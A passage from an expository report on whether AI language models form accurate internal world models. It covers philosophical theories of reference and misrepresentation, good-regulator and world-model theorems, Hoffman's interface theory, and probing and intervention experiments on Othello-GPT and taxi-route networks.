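If words belong to a community, perhaps a model can borrow their meanings without any intentions of its own. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen argue this way using an example. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel actually proved it. Although Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, she has said something false about him rather than something true about Gödel, because she picked up Peano's name from people who use it for him. Language models also pick up names that have a history of use from the texts they are trained on, so their outputs could refer in the same way.

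Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, start from a fictional credit-scoring system called SmartCredit. It gives an applicant named Lucie a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes 550 a measure of her creditworthiness, and being shown the network's roughly 150,000 connections doesn't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever think the answer lies mostly outside the network, in the history of how it came to produce such numbers. They also think existing externalist theories rely too heavily on human psychology, so they adapt them for machines. One of their principles, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, is that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training.

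The lighthouse fits this principle well. Nearly all of what the texts say about the tower's stripes, its keepers and the storm that broke its lamp comes from the striped tower in the harbor, and only the height comes from the other lighthouse. The striped tower is the dominant source, so the model's answer is about that tower and is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share the name Muhammad, so the name's vector may have no dominant source. Or the dominant source may be a famous boxer, in which case a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. Activations that depend on context weaken this objection too, because the texts about each Muhammad differ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that people borrow a name's reference only if they intend to use the name as others do. Someone who calls a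 pet aardvark Napoleon has not referred to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, and that they know of no clear argument that a language model could not have it.

Borrowing may explain what a model's words mean without explaining what its internal states represent. A photocopy of the guidebook contains the same false statement that the lighthouse is 83 meters tall, but nothing inside the photocopier misrepresents the lighthouse. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have compared language models in this respect to copiers that assemble new sentences from the words they copy. If that comparison is right, the model's answer about the lighthouse has derived intentionality. The answer is false by the standards of the people whose words the model reuses, while the model's activations may have no content at all. Cappelen and Dever's theory, by contrast,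 assigns content to the system through its own causal history. But SmartCredit's output is ambiguous in the same way as the answer about the lighthouse. SmartCredit learned from scores that human assessors had given, so 550 could represent Lucie's creditworthiness or the score an assessor would have given her.

### Where the positions part

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions and adds a sixth. The positions differ on whether models have inferential semantics (how words relate to one another) or also referential semantics (how words connect to the world). The table's last column applies each position to the lighthouse.

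| Position | Source of reference to the world | Is the lighthouse state wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | None | No, it is not about anything |
| Inferential semantics only | None | No, it has a role among other states but no referent |
| Reference through structure | A match between the model's internal structure and the world's | Yes, if the structure picks out this tower and not what people think of it |
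| Reference through communicative chains | The history of the words the model learned | Yes |
| Reference for chatbots only | Training on human feedback | Not before the feedback; afterward yes, unless the feedback taught human beliefs |
| Søgaard's combination | Both structure and history | Yes, if either source reaches the tower itself |

Søgaard places Searle and Bender and Koller in the first row, and Piantadosi and Hill in the second. He suspects that people who hold the first position really hold the second, since models obviously handle relations such as synonymy. He argues against both positions that researchers can match a model's vectors with those of a model for another language or for images, with little or no guidance, and that this would be impossible if the model had learned only how words relate to one another. He calls this connection weak reference because it links a model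 to some representation of the world, not to the world itself. A model can therefore have weak reference and still be wrong about the lighthouse's height, since it would perfectly match a database that also wrongly lists the height as 83 meters.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues, as Shea does, that matching structure is not enough by itself for content about the world. But it treats such content as possible even in a system confined to text, and as something experiments could confirm. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They examine several leading theories of representation, including informational and structural ones, and find strong evidence under each that activations refer to objects and can be true or false.

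Søgaard puts Coelho Mollo and Millière in the chatbots-only row on the basis of their 2023 draft. The published article fits there only loosely, because it also allows some grounding from pre-training. Søgaard objects that the chatbots-only view treats identical models differently. Suppose a pre-trained model already performs so well that fine-tuning leaves every weight unchanged. On this view, the model gains referential semantics through fine-tuning even though its weights are the same as before. If people then upload copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning, only some of those copies refer to anything, which Søgaard finds absurd.

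Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something very close to it. They say that if a pre-trained model ended up, by extraordinary luck, with exactly the weights of a fine-tuned one, it would still lack whatever content the other owes to fine-tuning. This follows from tying content to history, and anyone who accepts the same reasoning about Swampman has little reason to object here. But it creates a practical problem, because if two identical files produced "83 meters" through identical computations, an engineer would have to look up where each file came from to find out whether either answer was a mistake.

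Relying only on history also has problems. Søgaard imagines two models that learn from a single sentence about Benny slamming a door. One associates "door" with slamming and the other associates it with Benny. Both have the same causal connection to the text, but only the first has learned something about doors. This is a good reason to require that reference depend on the right states inside the model, and a history of selection may meet that requirement better than a causal chain alone. Søgaard suggests that different words may depend on different sources, such as internal structure for colors and communicative chains for proper names. The lighthouse answer involves both a name and a number, so a model could refer to the right tower through its name while its state for the height tracks the figure in the guidebooks.

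### Agents and alien contents

Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post raises two complications that their article mostly leaves aside. Many current systems combine a language model with search tools, stored notes and programs it can run. Suppose such an agent finds the surveyor's report and saves "38 meters" in its notes, while the underlying model's weights still make "83 meters" the more likely answer. The agent gives the right height as long as it consults the notes. It is unclear whether the agent represents the height correctly, or whether one part of it is right and another wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may need different accounts of their content, because each has its own history and role.

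The other complication is that what a model's states represent may not match human concepts. Its training is so unlike a human life that it may divide up the world in ways that help with prediction or reward but that people have no words for. The lighthouse state might represent some property that usually goes along with the tower's height, the height given in texts and the height people believe it to be, but is none of the three. The state could still be accurate or inaccurate about that property, but "83 meters" would be only a rough translation. Researchers would have to work out what the state represents before they could call it mistaken. They could begin by showing the model the surveyor's report, then asking it separately how tall the lighthouse is and what height most guidebooks give, and checking whether different internal states drive the two answers. If a single state drives both,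 the model may not distinguish a tower's height from its reputed height.

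## Whether success at a task requires an accurate internal model

Some theorems support the claim that a system must have an accurate model of whatever its goals depend on to reach them reliably, and others count against it. Which of them apply to a system depends on what its tasks are like. A drone that relies on a stored height to deliver lamp parts to the top of a lighthouse will fail if that height is wrong, so if it delivers them every week, the height is presumably right. But a drone could also make the delivery without storing a height, by climbing until its camera shows the gallery. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that all intelligent behavior can arise from such loops of sensing and acting, because the world is its own best model. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes further and argues that natural selection favors perception that does not match the world.

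### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, such as the part of a cow's nervous system that controls its blood temperature. The system is in some state s, the regulator takes an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing always happens. The proof is short:

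1. Take any regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy. It may act partly at random, with probabilities that depend on s.
2. Suppose that in some state s it sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Making the more common of these outcomes more common still would lower the entropy, which contradicts step 1.
3. So all the actions it takes in s lead to the same outcome.
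4. For each state, keep one of these actions and drop the rest. The outcomes stay the same, and the regulator now has exactly one action for each state of the system.

Conant and Ashby call this simplified regulator a model because it maps the system's states to its own actions. They conclude that a living brain, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

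Conant and Ashby's proof supports a much weaker claim than their title. The "model" in the proof is a rule that assigns an action to each state of the system. Such a rule doesn't predict anything, and Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it may be trivial. If a room stays at 20 degrees by itself, a thermostat that never turns on the heating is an optimal regulator, and its "model" of the room has one state. Conant and Ashby also note that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they would be unnecessarily complex. The proof lets the regulator's action depend on the system's true state, so it assumes accurate information. It also measures success by low entropy in the outcome, so a thermostat that held a house at exactly 5 degrees all winter would count as perfect. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to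 Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that observe only part of their environment. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable combined states, never leave it. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in this set, and treat the list as what the agent believes. These "beliefs" change with the agent's actions and sensor readings as a careful reasoner's would, except that the agent may forget things.

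Such beliefs can be trivial, however. The theorem applies to a doorstop because it keeps a door open, but a doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also say the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. In this report's terms, the doorstop's belief has only derived intentionality, and it can't be more or less accurate in any way that affects the door.

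*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021) proposes a different repair, arguing that an information bottleneck can force the regulator to contain a model. Suppose the warehouse robot looks over the shelves in the morning, must fit what it saw into a small memory, and learns only in the afternoon which part to fetch. It can't save the right action because it doesn't yet know the order, so it has to save where the parts are.

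### Adapting to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know in order to keep making good decisions when conditions change. Their answer is a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts what will happen if someone intervenes. They prove that an agent that makes the best decision after each of a large set of changes must have learned the causal model of everything that influences its reward. The proof relies on several assumptions:

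- The agent makes a decision that does not alter the conditions its reward depends on. Diagnosis fits this description and driving does not.
- The best decision depends on what those conditions are.
- The changes set or shift a variable without regard to the others, and the agent must cope with random mixtures of such changes to all the variables.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.

The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters, such as ones that make a variable affect how much the reward varies but never its average.

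An agent's decisions can reveal its internal model. Suppose a clerk recounts a shelf whenever its stock entry is more likely to be wrong than right. A manager tells the clerk that vandals have falsified a random share q of the entries, and the clerk starts recounting once q reaches 37.5 percent. If p is the ordinary rate of errors, then q + (1 − q)p = 0.5 at that point, so p is 20 percent. Anyone who sees these decisions can work out this figure without being told it. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole causal model, including relations among variables that the agent never observes.

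Real agents don't always make the best choice. If an agent's expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most δ, the recovered model is approximate, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ. The model may also omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment with several side effects. To make good decisions there without experimenting on anyone, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

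### Pursuing long-range goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and always observes which state the environment is in.

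The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching the charger, then shelf 7, then the loading dock, or a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From such an agent's choices alone, an algorithm can recover every transition probability with an error of at most

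√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The algorithm offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot sometimes slips when it turns on a wet patch. It must choose between slipping at most k times in ten turns and slipping more than k times, and its first action commits it to one option. If it slips 30 percent of the time, "more than k" is the better bet up to k = 2, and "at most k" is better from k = 3. The value of k at which a capable robot switches therefore shows that it slips about three times in ten. More turns give a finer estimate, so the error shrinks as n grows.

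For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) has an error of at most 0.1 at depth 51. At depth 201, the limit falls to 0.05. An agent that manages only a quarter of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.75) still has an error of at most 0.1 at depth 201, so even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. When δ is small and the depth n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n. But the model can still miss rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible.

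The formula sets no limit for short-sighted agents, because at n = 1 it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove that a better method would not fix this, because even an agent that is optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next action need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is more likely to work. It will choose left over right whether the chances of success are 90 and 80 percent or 20 and 10 percent. By contrast, an agent weighing a long plan against a shortcut has to know how large the chances are.

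Requiring an agent to do well at every goal is a very strong condition, but Richens and colleagues found that it may not be necessary. They trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, but the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

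A model that is good enough for every goal in one environment may still leave out causes. If two variables always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other to change. It would need to know this if someone changed one of them directly, so adapting to new conditions takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

These theorems use "contain" in a weak sense. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the 2025 theorem, and one could compute the transition probabilities from it, although no entry stands for any of them. Richens and colleagues show that the information is there, but say they have not shown that an agent uses its model. Their result meets only the loosest of the three conceptions of representation that Baker and colleagues distinguish. A variant of the theorem comes closer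 to misrepresentation. If an agent does well by the standard of its own model, whatever the world is like, then the same algorithm recovers that model, which may be false. The algorithm might reveal, for instance, that a robot acts as if it slipped 10 percent of the time on a patch where it actually slips 30 percent.

### Interface theory

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and sit in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is neither blue nor in a corner. The icon is useful because it hides the computer's circuits. Hoffman argues that natural selection favors perceptions only for guiding useful action, not for resembling the world. One of his examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with shiny brown beer bottles. *Natural selection and veridical perception* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) adds that an interface needs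 less information than an accurate picture, so it saves time and energy.

Suppose a frog's eggs do best in moderately salty water. Salinity, x, runs from 0 to 100, and the payoff for laying eggs in a pool is 50 − |x − 50|, which is 50 in the middle and 0 at both ends. A "salinity frog" has two perceptual states, "above 50" and "not above 50". Pools at 55 and 95 put it in the same state, so it can't tell them apart, although their payoffs are 45 and 5. A "payoff frog" has one state for pools with a payoff of at least 25 (salinity between 25 and 75) and another for the rest, so it picks the pool at 55. Over many random pairs of pools, the payoff frog averages 31.25 and the salinity frog averages 25, which is no better than guessing.

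In Hoffman's terms, the salinity frog is veridical because its states preserve the order of salinities, and the payoff frog has an interface. He and his colleagues simulated evolution with choices of this kind, and the interface strategies drove the veridical ones to extinction. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues then compared a strategy that estimates the true state of the world and acts on the estimate with one that maximizes expected payoff. They proved a general theorem that the payoff strategy does consistently better and that its advantage grows with the number of possible perceptions.

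Suppose a murky pool has a 40 percent chance of having a salinity of 50, and a 30 percent chance each of 0 and 100. A clear pool certainly has a salinity of 30. The truth strategy assumes the murky pool is at its most likely salinity, 50, and chooses it, expecting a payoff of 50. But salinities of 0 and 100 pay nothing, so the murky pool pays only 20 on average, while the clear one pays 30. The truth strategy loses because it ignores the other possible salinities. A frog that kept track of all three probabilities would have a more accurate picture than either strategy requires, and it would also choose the clear pool. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but a weaker one against having an accurate model. Calculating expected payoffs also requires those probabilities, unless evolution has already built in the answer, which it can do only for payoffs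 that stay the same.

Others dispute the argument's notion of truth. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen argued that we must say what a perception represents before calling it true or false, and that Hoffman's argument supports accurate perception of payoffs. On Millikan's theory, for example, the payoff frog's state could mean "good for eggs" and be true. Hoffman rejected these criticisms in a response published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019). By his definition, veridical perception must preserve the structure of the objective world, and the payoff frog's states do not preserve the order of salinities. Cohen and Hoffman can both be right, since a state can track payoff accurately and salinity badly.

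In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, the psychologist John Hummel objects that the simulations give the veridical perceiver useless categories. Hoffman and his co-authors reply in *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that veridical perception, however defined, can't compete with an interface. The frog results partly support each position. A frog with four states, one for each quarter of the salinity scale, averages 31.25 if it prefers the middle two. This matches the payoff frog's average while preserving the order of salinities. But a payoff frog with four states would average 32.8. With a single, unchanging payoff and an equal number of states, sorting by payoff scores higher than sorting by salinity.

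### One perceiver, several goals

Now suppose the frogs also have to eat, and prey is more plentiful in saltier water, so the payoff for feeding equals the salinity, x. The payoff frog can't tell a pool at 70 from one at 30, because both fall in its favored band. The salinity frog picks 70. Over random pairs of pools, the salinity frog averages 62.5 and the payoff frog averages 50, the same as guessing. The salinity frog gains 12.5 over guessing when it feeds, twice the 6.25 the payoff frog gains over guessing when it lays eggs, so the salinity frog does better overall if more than a third of their choices are about food.

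Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), based a model of this kind on bark beetles, which choose trees by both their smell and the color of their bark. In his reconstruction of Hoffman's model, perception sorts a quantity into four categories, and the animal always picks the option in the highest-ranked category. With one payoff that peaks in the middle, the best interface scores 0.67 and the best order-preserving strategy scores 0.48. Martínez then lets the payoff peak at a low value for dark trees and at a high value for light ones. The beetle's sense of smell does not register color, but its decision-making does. Order-preserving perception now scores 0.66 and the best interface only 0.44. The interface scores higher again when the two peaks are less than about one standard deviation apart, because the beetle then has practically one goal.

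In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered varied goals. They saw "no principled reason why" additional payoffs should produce veridical perception, but left the question open until someone built detailed models. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues adapted the simulations that had supported interface theory. Their agents chose among 11 levels of a resource but saw each level only as red or green. Each agent kept the same color scheme for life but always knew which payoff currently applied. Over 1,500 generations, successful agents had more offspring, with occasional mutations.

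| Payoffs in the simulation | Runs in which a veridical color scheme became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |
| 2 nearly identical payoffs | 10% |
| 2 payoffs with about half their area in common | 91% |
| 2 very different payoffs | 100% |

The variety of goals thus matters more than their number. Berke and colleagues argue that perception tuned to the average payoff across all goals would not be enough, because an animal needs to know what a thing is worth for its current goal. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues reach a similar result with a version of Hoffman's model in which the environment changes. Organisms with at least partly accurate perception do better after such changes.

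The most promising defense of interface theory is that perception could switch interfaces whenever the goal changes. Berke and colleagues think human perception is too rigid for this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. Their conclusion depends on this rigidity, which they acknowledge is controversial. It also depends on a shortage of perceptual dimensions, since an animal with more dimensions than tasks could devote one to each payoff. The usual winner in their simulations counted as "veridical" even though it only divided the 11 levels into a lower and an upper group, so the claim that people "perceive the world as it is" goes well beyond the result.

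Accuracy can help even with a single goal if the system has to change the quantity rather than only choose between options. Pools with salinities of 10 and 90 both have a payoff of 10, but a keeper who wants to improve them has to add salt to the first and fresh water to the second. To know which to add, the keeper needs to know whether a pool is above or below 50, which the payoff alone does not reveal. That distinction was useless to the salinity frog when it was choosing where to lay its eggs.

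### Which kinds of training favor fidelity

Training on one narrow task rewards a network for discarding whatever the task does not require. If the warehouse's camera network only has to decide whether a bin is full, it does not need to distinguish bolts from nuts. Accuracy becomes useful when later tasks need distinctions that the first task did not. The pressure toward accuracy is strongest when the tasks differ greatly, share a limited set of internal states, and become known only after the system has processed its input. A network that receives the instruction together with the photograph can process the same photograph differently for each instruction, a kind of switching that Berke and colleagues rule out for human vision. A very large network may also have room for a separate shortcut for each task, so varied training alone is less of a guarantee of accuracy in such a network than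 in a small brain such as a frog's.

Training a system on long-range goals puts pressure on it to learn what its actions lead to, even if it can observe the world at every step. A drone that climbs until it sees a lighthouse's gallery doesn't need to store the gallery's height. But if it has enough battery to reach only one of two lighthouses, it has to judge which one before takeoff. Brooks's advice to consult the world works for facts a system can check in time, but much less well for the results of choices it can't take back. Training adds little of this pressure when the system can easily correct its mistakes or when only the next action counts.

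*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, and the theorems require accuracy only about what affects success. The model can therefore misrepresent or omit properties that never affect success and events too rare to change it much.

The theorems also apply only to agents that already succeed, and training may not produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn causes, but it can't learn them if its training data are compatible with several causal models. A network that has seen bolts only in red bins can't learn whether the bolts or the red bins earned its reward.

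Finally, success requires accuracy only about whatever determines success, which for a chatbot trained on judges' ratings may be what the judges believe.

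## Testing how accurate a trained model's world model is

A theorem can show that a capable agent contains information about its environment, but researchers need experiments to find out how accurate a particular network's world model is. They can train a probe to predict the state of the world from the network's activations. They can also change the activations and see whether the network's behavior changes to match, or check whether its outputs are consistent with a single correct model. A network with a faulty world model can pass any one of these tests.

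### Reading a board off the activations

Much of this work uses Othello-GPT, the small network that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite as evidence that pre-training can produce states about the world. Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move from only the list of squares played so far, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board.

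The researchers trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that opened with a particular one of the four possible first moves and retrained the network, it still made errors only 0.02 percent of the time on games it had never seen.

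Next, they trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only weighs and adds activations, was wrong about at least 20 percent of the squares. A probe with an extra layer reduced the error to 1.7 percent. A probe this flexible might compute the board itself from activations that only recorded the moves, so Li and colleagues also tried it on an untrained network. Its error rate there was always at least 25 percent, which suggests that its accuracy on the trained network comes mostly from what that network learned.

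Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation in the same network by training the probe to label each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, treat this as a weakness of probes, because the result depends on how the researcher chooses to describe the world. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and, without using labeled examples, matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

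Even a very accurate probe can hide an error. Suppose a network always represented the corner discs as the opposite color. A probe trained on the true boards would learn to reverse the corners, and its readout would be perfect. High accuracy therefore shows that the true board can be recovered from the activations. It doesn't show that the network represents the board correctly or uses what the probe finds.

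### Changing the activations

To test for use, Li and colleagues edited the network's activations in the middle of a game:

1. They ran the network on a partial game and read the board off its activations with the nonlinear probe.
2. They picked one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
3. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the altered board.
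4. They repeated the adjustment in every later layer. In one example, after an edit to a single layer, the next layer had restored the original disc.
5. They compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in play and 1,000 that no legal game can reach. They counted an error whenever the network's predictions left out a move that was legal on the altered board or included one that was illegal. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for the possible boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the impossible ones. The result for impossible boards is especially good evidence, since training could not have taught the network a response to any of them.

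This experiment shows that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves, but it doesn't show that the representation is usually correct. Testing that requires comparing it with real boards. An edit can also push activations into patterns that never arise when the network runs normally, so the network's response to an edit may be a poor guide to its normal behavior. The result covers only move prediction, and a network could use something other than this representation to count discs.

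### A definition of misrepresentation inside a network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* develops experiments like this one into an account of what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm has to be a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simplified description that correctly predicts the effects of changes. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. The account requires a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a translation ω from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm, such that for every permitted change i,

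τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running it.

One of the paper's examples is a test that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair does (B₂), then checks whether B₁ equals B₂. To find B₂ in a network, a researcher can run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a run with a different second pair, and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Experimenters found that a trained network carried out this algorithm, although no group of neurons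 corresponded to B₁ or B₂. They first had to rotate the space of activations, so that each value corresponded to a combination of neurons' activations.

Now suppose that a network follows this algorithm almost perfectly. For one pair of faces, a smile and a frown, its activations enter the state that normally occurs when the second pair matches, and the network gives the wrong answer. The paper says it is natural to call this state a misrepresentation of the two faces as the same, and that this may help explain the wrong answer. Similarly, Othello-GPT would misrepresent a black disc as white if its activations entered the state that normally occurs when that square holds a white disc, and the rest of the network then predicted moves for a white disc.

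This definition faces a version of the disjunction problem. Someone could write a rival algorithm in which B₂ means "the second pair matches, or it is this smile and this frown". The rival fits the network perfectly, so strictly speaking the network is carrying out the rival and makes no mistake. The paper suggests two reasons to prefer the original. A larger system might treat the answer as an error and correct it, which would pull the network toward the original algorithm over time. The original may also be simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict more. The second reason seems strong when exceptions are few and scattered, because nobody could have written them into the rival before observing them. But if the exceptions follow a pattern, such as every pair of faces in dim light, a rival that includes the pattern would predict new cases better, and there would be less reason to call the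 exceptions errors.

The choice of translations also matters. If τ can be any function, the account may attribute far too many algorithms to the same network, much as Newman found that a structure fits almost anything. Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations. However, according to the paper, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have turned out to use representations that no linear translation uncovers.

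### Worlds as finite automata

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests that need only a model's outputs. They consider worlds that can be described as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of tokens, and a rule that determines which tokens are allowed in each state and which state each one leads to. In Othello, the state is the board and whose turn it is, and the tokens are moves. A model recovers the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it can produce exactly the continuations that the automaton allows.

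Vafa and colleagues prove that a model's world model is accurate if and only if the model always gets the set of allowed next tokens exactly right. But a model that is almost always right about the next token can be almost completely wrong about the world, so it can do well on the usual test, which checks how often a model's next token is legal. Their example is cumulative Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns of height n until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column has room. Consider a model that gives each column a probability of one in seven, whatever the state of the board. The state is the number of discs in each column, so there are (n + 1)⁷ states, and in n⁷ of them no column is full. With 1,000 rows, every move is legal in (1000/1001)⁷ of the states, or about 99.3 percent, so the model passes the test more than 99 percent of the time without any information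 about the board.

Different boards can allow the same moves for a long time. Suppose column 3 has room for 1,000 discs and holds ten on one board and eleven on another, and the boards are otherwise the same. Dropping 990 more discs into column 3 is legal on the first board but not on the second, while any shorter sequence of moves is legal on both or on neither. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence distinguishes them, but a test has to use sequences long enough to find the difference.

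Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two tests:

- Sequence compression uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Sequence distinction uses two sequences that lead to different states. Precision is the share of the continuations that the model allows after only the first sequence for which this is correct. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model recognizes.

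The researchers counted a token as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1 percent. To test compression, they sampled 30 continuations after the first sequence and checked whether the model also allowed each one after the second. A single disagreement counted as a failure, so the test is strict. The model that ignores the Connect-4 board would still pass, because it treats every sequence alike, but its recall on distinction would be zero.

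### Taxi routes in Manhattan

To apply these tests to a map, Vafa and colleagues converted New York taxi rides into lists of directions. Each list gave an origin and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" and "east". Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks on three kinds of route between intersections: the shortest path, the shortest path after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a random walk.

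| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks did well on the older measures. Nearly every turn was legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from the last layer's activations. The network trained on shortest paths even found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips. But when two routes led to the same corner on the way to the same destination, that network allowed the same continuations after both only about a tenth of the time. The probe worked because the activations encoded the location,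 but the network's later turns also depended on the route taken to get there.

Some of this behavior may be reasonable for the network trained on noisy paths. If the earlier turns avoided a street, a good predictor could infer that the street is slow and plan the rest of the trip around it. This explanation doesn't apply to ordinary shortest paths, because the best way to continue depends only on the current corner and the destination.

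The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever possible. When a network gave an impossible turn, they added the street that fit the most of the turns that followed. The map for the network trained on random walks contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. Occasional mistakes in following a correct map would not explain these errors. When the researchers added random mistakes to valid routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

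The faults also affected performance. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one, as a road closure might require. When they replaced 1 percent of turns, the network trained on shortest paths completed about two-thirds of its trips with valid directions. At 10 percent, it completed fewer than one in ten. The network trained on random walks completed more than 90 percent of its trips even when half of its turns were replaced.

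Random walks probably led to a better model because they cover more of the city's possible situations. A car on the shortest path never turns away from its destination, so a training set of such trips has no examples of how to continue after a wrong turn. This fits the theorems that connect accurate models with adapting to changed conditions. The random-walk set was also the largest, but size alone doesn't explain the difference. The noisy set contained 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path set, and the network trained on it was larger, yet that network did no better on compression than the one trained on shortest paths.

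Even the random-walk network failed half of the compression tests. It scored 100 percent when the researchers compared only the next turn, so its inconsistencies appeared only further along the route. Because it also handled most detours well, a low compression score is better evidence that a model is incoherent than that it will fail at a given task.

### Othello games and seating puzzles

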